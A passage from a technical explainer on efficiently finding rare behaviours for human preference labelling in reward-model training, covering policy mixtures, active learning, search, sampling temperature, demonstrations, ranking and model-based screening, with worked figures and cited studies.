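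When someone knows roughly how often each policy produces each subgroup, they can calculate the cheapest mixture. Suppose a labeller wants 100 runs to the left exit and 40 to the right exit, all from right-hand starts. The rates below are invented:

| Right-hand starts only | Base policy | Fine-tuned policy | Runs wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left exit | 5% | 30% | 100 |
| Right exit | 4% | 0.5% | 40 |

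The fine-tuned policy supplies left exits quickly but would need 8,000 runs to supply the right exits. The base policy would produce 40 right exits in 1,000 runs, but only 50 left exits. With *b* base runs and *f* fine-tuned runs, both quotas are exactly met on average when

$$0.05\,b + 0.30\,f = 100, \qquad 0.04\,b + 0.005\,f = 40$$

Solving the two equations and rounding up gives 979 base runs and 171 fine-tuned runs.

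| Source | Runs needed | Watching time at ten seconds a run |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned policy only | 8,000 | 22.2 hours |
| Base policy only | 2,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Half from each | 1,778 | 4.9 hours |
| 979 base and 171 fine-tuned | 1,150 | 3.2 hours |

Mixing saves time here because each policy falls short on a different quota. If the labeller wanted only 50 left exits, the base policy alone would meet both quotas in 1,000 runs, and adding fine-tuned runs would only increase the total.

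The best split between fine-tuned and base runs depends little on what each run costs to review. It takes six base runs to produce as many left exits as one fine-tuned run (0.30 / 0.05), and eight fine-tuned runs to produce as many right exits as one base run (0.04 / 0.005). The same split therefore remains the cheapest as long as a base run costs between one-sixth and eight times as much to review as a fine-tuned run.

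These numbers meet the quotas only on average, so a labeller who stopped at 1,150 runs would often be a few examples short. Increasing the base runs by 30%, which brings the total to about 1,270, would give roughly a 95% chance of finding at least 40 right exits.

The reward model can also learn an incidental feature from the mixture. About 98% of the right-exit runs would come from the base policy, compared with about half of the left-exit runs, so the base policy's roundabout movement would help predict which exit a run took. The labeller can remove that clue by comparing the base policy's right-exit runs only with left-exit runs from the same policy, of which this split supplies about 49. The 51 or so left-exit runs from the fine-tuned policy can still be compared with other left-exit runs to teach qualities such as directness.

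## How can people find rare examples in fewer hours?

Even with the most efficient mixture of policies in the last example, people had to watch 1,150 runs to collect 140 useful ones. Researchers could save much of that time by searching for the behaviour directly, making the policy produce it more often, asking questions that are quicker to answer, or having a model screen the runs first. But each of these methods favours some examples over others, and a reward model can learn whatever the favoured examples have in common.

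### Why uncertain cases are a poor place to start

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by selecting which items people label. Usually, a classifier trained on the existing labels selects the items it is least certain about, people label them, and the classifier is trained again. This suits a classifier that already has examples of every category and needs to distinguish between them more accurately.

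Uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples a classifier is least sure about for labelling, helps little until the first example of a rare behaviour has been found. Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* that a standard classifier cannot be uncertain about a class that is absent from its training data, so the method may use up its labelling budget before finding a single example.

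Finding one rare example may not be enough either. *Active Learning for Skewed Data Sets* (Kazerouni, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with points on a plane, where the positive points form two separate clusters. The classifier starts with eight labelled points, and in each round people label the four points nearest its boundary. These points keep coming from the same area, so it may take a very long time to reach the other cluster. If two of the four are chosen from the least explored areas, the second cluster turns up quickly, and choosing points near the boundary can then find more positives around it.

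The game agent's runs to the right jumppad could split in the same way. A classifier trained on successful runs only from the bottom-left spawn point might keep selecting near misses from there for labelling, while confidently rejecting every run that started on the right.

### What a search adds

People can often find an example if they have something to search. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) shows how much labelling this can save. Suppose the numbers between 0 and 1 are positive only inside one unknown interval that covers 1% of the range. Someone who can only ask about one point at a time may need about 100 questions to hit the interval. Once they have one positive point, they can find each end to within a thousandth by repeated halving, using about ten questions per end. In general, if ε is the error allowed, the number of labels falls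 from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

The algorithm starts with a rule that classifies everything as negative, and a person searches for an item the rule misclassifies. The algorithm then uses labels to refine the rule, and the person searches for another mistake. If the positives form *k* separate intervals, the algorithm needs at most *k* + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 13 for three intervals and an error of 0.1%. It uses labels wherever it can, because a search usually takes more effort than a label.

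The guarantee assumes that a search always finds a mistake if there is one, but people miss mistakes they don't know how to look for. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be a useful search term. Articles that use "birth control", which looks precise, lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

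Whether to search at all depends on how rare the behaviour is. If finding one example by searching takes *f* of someone's time, including failed attempts, and judging one random sample takes *s*, searching pays when

$$f < \frac{s}{p}$$

For ten-second runs, searching saves time only if it takes less than 33 seconds per example at a rate of 30%, 17 minutes at 1% or 56 minutes at 0.3%. Near-duplicates should not count as separate examples. If only one in three search results shows anything new, a search that takes five minutes per result takes 15 minutes per useful example, which saves little time at a rate of 1%.

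Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, studied how to divide human effort between such tasks for advertisers who wanted to avoid appearing beside hate speech or pornography. More recently, *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification* simulated a user who starts with no labels. Adding text search gave the classifier its first positive documents without making it generalise worse. But performance estimates were biased when the documents did not come from a random sample, so a team that searches for training examples still needs a separate test set.

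A search also needs a collection. Collections of text often exist already, and the game study had 71,940 recordings of human play. But a policy has to produce its own runs before people can search them, so searching those runs saves viewing time but not computing time.

### Using one example to find others

A single example can guide an automatic search. Hartford and colleagues wanted sentences for each meaning of a word, such as "bass" the fish, which is far less common online than "bass" the low sound. They took one example of each meaning from a dictionary and used a language model to turn every sentence into a list of numbers, so that similar uses of the word lay close together. If *dᵢ* is a sentence's distance from the dictionary example, the chance of picking it for labelling is

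$$q_i \propto e^{-d_i/\lambda}$$

where λ sets how quickly interest falls with distance. Once the search has found a meaning, ordinary active learning takes over.

An example can bias the search. Under the same formula, a sentence five λ further from the example than another is 148 times less likely to reach a labeller. If the wanted behaviour has two very different forms and the example shows only one, the search may hardly ever find the other.

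Hartford and colleagues also stop searching for a meaning once they can show it is rarer than a chosen threshold. They prove that their method needs only logarithmically more labels than a method that is given every meaning's frequency in advance. Showing that a meaning is rare still takes many labels. If the samples are random, it takes about 600 labels without an example to show with 95% confidence that a meaning's rate is below 0.5%.

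### When the first examples leave something out

Silcock and Löwe tested whether active learning can make up for starting examples that cover only part of the target class. Their hardest task was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. Each run began with 50 examples of this hate speech, all aimed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. The methods then chose 1,000 more comments to label over ten rounds. The researchers measured how well the final classifier recognised hate speech against the seven groups missing from the starting examples.

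Uncertainty sampling picked the comments for which the classifier's predictions were least certain. Discriminative active learning trained a second model to distinguish labelled comments from unlabelled ones, and picked the unlabelled comments least like those already labelled. The counts for random sampling below are expected values calculated from the make-up of the collection.

| Method | Target comments among 1,000 labels | From the missing groups | Missing-group hate speech recognised |
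|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | About 12 | About 8 | 17% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 69 | 27 | 2% |
| Discriminative active learning | 101 | 94 | 55% |

Silcock and Löwe conclude that uncertainty sampling reinforces the bias of the first examples, but the counts only partly support this. Uncertainty sampling found about three times as many comments from the missing groups as random sampling would, yet its classifier recognised fewer of them. That classifier also recognised only 10% of the hate speech aimed at Muslims, so it rarely flagged anything. Someone who only wanted examples to compare would still have done better with uncertainty sampling than with random sampling, and much better with the discriminative method.

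The advantage depends on the task. In a test on news articles, the researchers combined world news and sport into a target class that made up 1% of the collection, but started with target examples from world news only. Every active method ended up recognising 86% to 91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random sampling. The discriminative method found only 83 target articles, against 219 for uncertainty sampling, because most of the articles unlike the labelled ones were irrelevant.

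Runs that look different from earlier ones are also more likely to be odd in other ways. A reward model trained on them could learn to give higher scores to odd runs, unless the losing runs in the comparisons are odd too.

### Making the policy produce more examples

The simplest way to steer a policy is to choose where it starts. Starting every run on the right halved the viewing time needed to find the game agent's missing combination. A developer could also control what the agent has just seen. Jelley and colleagues compare a language model's prompt to an agent's opening view plus any earlier observations and actions. Their test episodes began with an empty memory, but the agent could instead start with the last few seconds of a recording of a person heading right, which they did not try.

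If all the wanted runs have such an assisted start and the others don't, the start will predict the label. Using the same start for both runs in each comparison prevents this.

Raising the sampling temperature makes a policy's unlikely choices more common. At temperature *T*, the probability of each choice becomes proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). If a policy picks one of two routes 1% of the time, a temperature of 2 raises that to 9%. But the change normally applies to every step, including those with only one sensible choice.

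Suppose 100 steps follow the fork, and the policy has a 99.9% chance of staying on course at each one. At the normal temperature, about 0.9% of runs take the rare route and finish it. At a temperature of 2, the chance of a mistake at each step rises from 0.1% to 3.1%, so only 4% of runs stay on course and the share that complete the rare route falls to 0.4%. Raising the temperature only at the fork would increase that share to about 8%, but that requires knowing where the fork is.

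Asking a language model for the rare behaviour can work much better than raising the temperature, as long as the model still responds to the request. The requested examples may be more exaggerated than spontaneous ones. The reward model should be given the original prompt without the request, because otherwise it may learn only to favour answers that follow instructions.

People can also demonstrate the behaviour. If a player needs a minute to record each run from a right-hand spawn point to the right jumppad, 20 examples take 20 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours of watching the fine-tuned policy. However, a reward model trained to prefer these human runs to the policy's runs may learn to recognise human play rather than the choice of jumppad. Pairing each demonstration with a human run to another jumppad would avoid this.

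Some behaviours are hard to demonstrate. Recording human hand movements, for example, usually takes special equipment such as gloves, and the movements then have to be converted to fit a robot. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated robot hands to move more naturally, so they asked people to compare videos of the robot instead.

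### Training several different policies

Ding and colleagues trained ten policies for each task to get varied videos to compare. Policies that differed only in their random seed tended to behave alike, so the team added a term to the training objective that rewarded each policy for differing from the earlier ones. On three tasks, this raised a diversity score from 53.0 to 58.7, from 77.9 to 78.4 and from 53.8 to 57.3. Success rates rose on two of the tasks and hardly changed on the third.

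These gains in variety are modest, and the comparison doesn't show whether they made the labels more useful. Each round still needed 1,000 comparisons at 10 to 20 seconds each, or roughly three to six hours of judging.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB2*, tested the effect on learning more directly. They trained three policies at once, one of which only maximised the current reward model's score. The other two also received a bonus for behaviour from which another model could identify the policy that produced it, but only while their scores stayed above roughly 90% of the first policy's. The comparisons used behaviour from all three.

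A program simulated the human teacher. In one set of tests, it answered at random whenever the true rewards of two clips were within 10% of each other, to imitate people struggling to tell similar clips apart. The table compares PB2 with Hu and colleagues' method, which takes its comparisons from a single policy's recent behaviour. Higher scores are better.

| Test | PB2 | Recent behaviour of one policy |
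|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker, random answers on similar clips | About 750 | About 400 |
| Navigation, 4 comparisons | −211 | −406 |
| Navigation, 10 comparisons | −127 | −112 |
| Maze, 8 comparisons | 19 | 31 |
| Maze, 20 comparisons | 146 | 111 |

When the teacher made no mistakes on the walking and running tasks, the two methods performed about equally well. Driss and colleagues attribute the advantage seen with an imperfect teacher to clips that are easier to tell apart. The navigation and maze results are much less certain because they come from five runs each and often vary by more than the gap between the methods.

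Training three policies takes more computing than training one. A larger group might cover more behaviours, but the researchers could make only about ten comparisons in each round, so they kept the group small.

The rule that makes PB2 efficient could also make it miss a rare desired behaviour. A policy earns the bonus only if the current reward model scores it nearly as high as the best policy. If that model underrates the right jumppad, a policy that starts going there loses its bonus and has to return to behaviour the model scores higher. Envelope sampling depends less on the current scores.

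### Getting more from each viewing

Ranking five runs as a group gives nearly three times as much information per run watched as judging pairs. The fourfold gain that Jelley and colleagues calculate would take a group of about nine, because

$$\frac{\log_2(9!)}{9} \approx 2.05 \text{ bits per run}$$

compared with 0.5 bits for pairs.

Ranking runs reduces the time people spend watching them, but not the time they spend deciding between them. Five runs can be ordered in 120 ways, and a yes-or-no judgement provides at most one bit of information, so ranking them takes the equivalent of at least seven such judgements. Ranking therefore helps most when the runs are long and the differences between them are obvious.

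It also helps little with rare behaviour until a search has found some examples. A labeller can then rank each example against four ordinary runs that have the same starting point and a similar speed.

Simpler questions can also save labelling time. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, trained a two-armed robot to take a towel from a pile, fold it and put it in a box. Labellers judged whether the robot was making progress, going backwards or standing still, instead of marking where each stage of the task began and ended, as they had previously. With five labellers, the simpler labels raised output from 100 to 250 samples per person in an eight-hour shift.

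The robot's success rate rose from 78.5% to 92.3% when a reward model trained on the new labels replaced an earlier one. The new reward model also had a different design, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement. Then changing how the policy used the rewards raised the success rate to 99.4%.

A simpler label also records less. Two ways of folding a towel can both count as progress, so progress labels would not help someone find the less common one. To find rare examples quickly, it is better to ask labellers whether the run shows the wanted behaviour. They still have to watch enough of the run to tell, which is probably most of a ten-second run.

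Some labels need no human time. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, collected 50,000 steps of behaviour from a random policy, gave every step the lowest possible reward, and trained the reward model on them. The agent then practised briefly before people were asked for any preferences, so that they did not spend time judging more of the same poor behaviour.

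The method significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 combinations of task and algorithm, and never made it significantly worse. A program supplied the preferences in those tests, but the method also helped in a study with 16 people on two simpler tasks.

Labelling a random policy's runs as bad without watching them works because almost everything a random policy does is bad. In *Bleeding Edge*, a random agent never reaches a jumppad, so its runs could safely be labelled bad, but they could teach a reward model only that reaching some jumppad is better than reaching none. Ordinary runs of the fine-tuned policy would help the model distinguish between jumppads, but they could also include the wanted behaviour. If 1% of them did, labelling 1,000 unwatched runs as bad would give the lowest score to about ten examples of that behaviour.

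### Having a model screen or label

A model can process far more samples per hour than a person can. In the towel-folding study, a general vision-language model labelled about 3,000 samples in eight hours on one graphics processor, 12 times as many as a person using the simpler labels. Mao and colleagues also trained their own model on human labels, and it processed more than 400,000. They call this a speed-up of more than 133 times over people, but that figure matches the ratio to the vision-language model. The ratio to a person using the simpler labels is about 1,600.

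The general model was less precise and often got the start of each stage wrong. The specialised model correctly classified all 24 runs in one test, 12 successes and 12 failures. With so few runs, its true error rate could be as high as about 12%.

AI labels vary much more in accuracy than in price. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested a large pre-trained model's labels on unbalanced collections of text and images in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026). They weighted every class equally when measuring accuracy, so a model could not score well by recognising only common classes. The pre-trained model alone scored 92% on one set of photographs, 16% on a set of medical images and 6% on one set of texts.

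Zhang and colleagues split the labelling between a pre-trained model and people. They multiply the pre-trained model's probabilities by those of a smaller classifier, accept the pre-trained model's label when the combined prediction is confident, and send some of the uncertain cases to people. They report needing less than half as many human labels as the best existing method.

The saving varies between datasets. When people labelled 10% of the photographs, the combined method reached 89%, compared with 41% for the best alternative. On the texts where the pre-trained model scored 6%, the combined method reached 69.7%, slightly below the best alternative's 70.4%. The combined method helped most where the pre-trained model was already good, and on those photographs the pre-trained model's labels alone were slightly better than the combined method's.

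The method's handling of rare classes also carries a risk. It multiplies each item's uncertainty by the size of the class the pre-trained model assigns it to, divided by the size of the largest class. If the model assigns 100 times fewer items to a rare class than to the largest one, the method divides those items' uncertainty by 100. Most of them then count as confident, so they enter the training data as examples of the rare class without anyone checking them. People are equally unlikely to see a rare example that the model confidently places in a common class.

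Using the model only to screen is safer, because a person still checks everything it flags. In the hate-speech experiment, the results of the best classifier for the missing groups imply that roughly one in ten flagged comments was a true example, compared with one in 72 in the whole collection. Reading only the flagged comments would cut the work per example by about six-sevenths, but readers would miss nearly half of the examples. With the classifier trained by uncertainty sampling, they would have missed 98% of the examples from the missing groups.

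Checking a random sample of the runs a screen rejects is slow. Suppose the screen flags 585 of 10,000 ten-second runs and misses ten that show the wanted behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those ten, a person would have to watch about 2,400 rejected runs, which would take nearly seven hours.

Testing the screen on known examples is quicker. Someone could record five demonstrations of the behaviour from each of the four spawn points, run the screen on all 20, and see whether it rejects all five from any spawn point. The screen could pass this test and still miss examples in the policy's own runs, which may be clumsier, so the test should also include the first few examples the policy produces from each spawn point.
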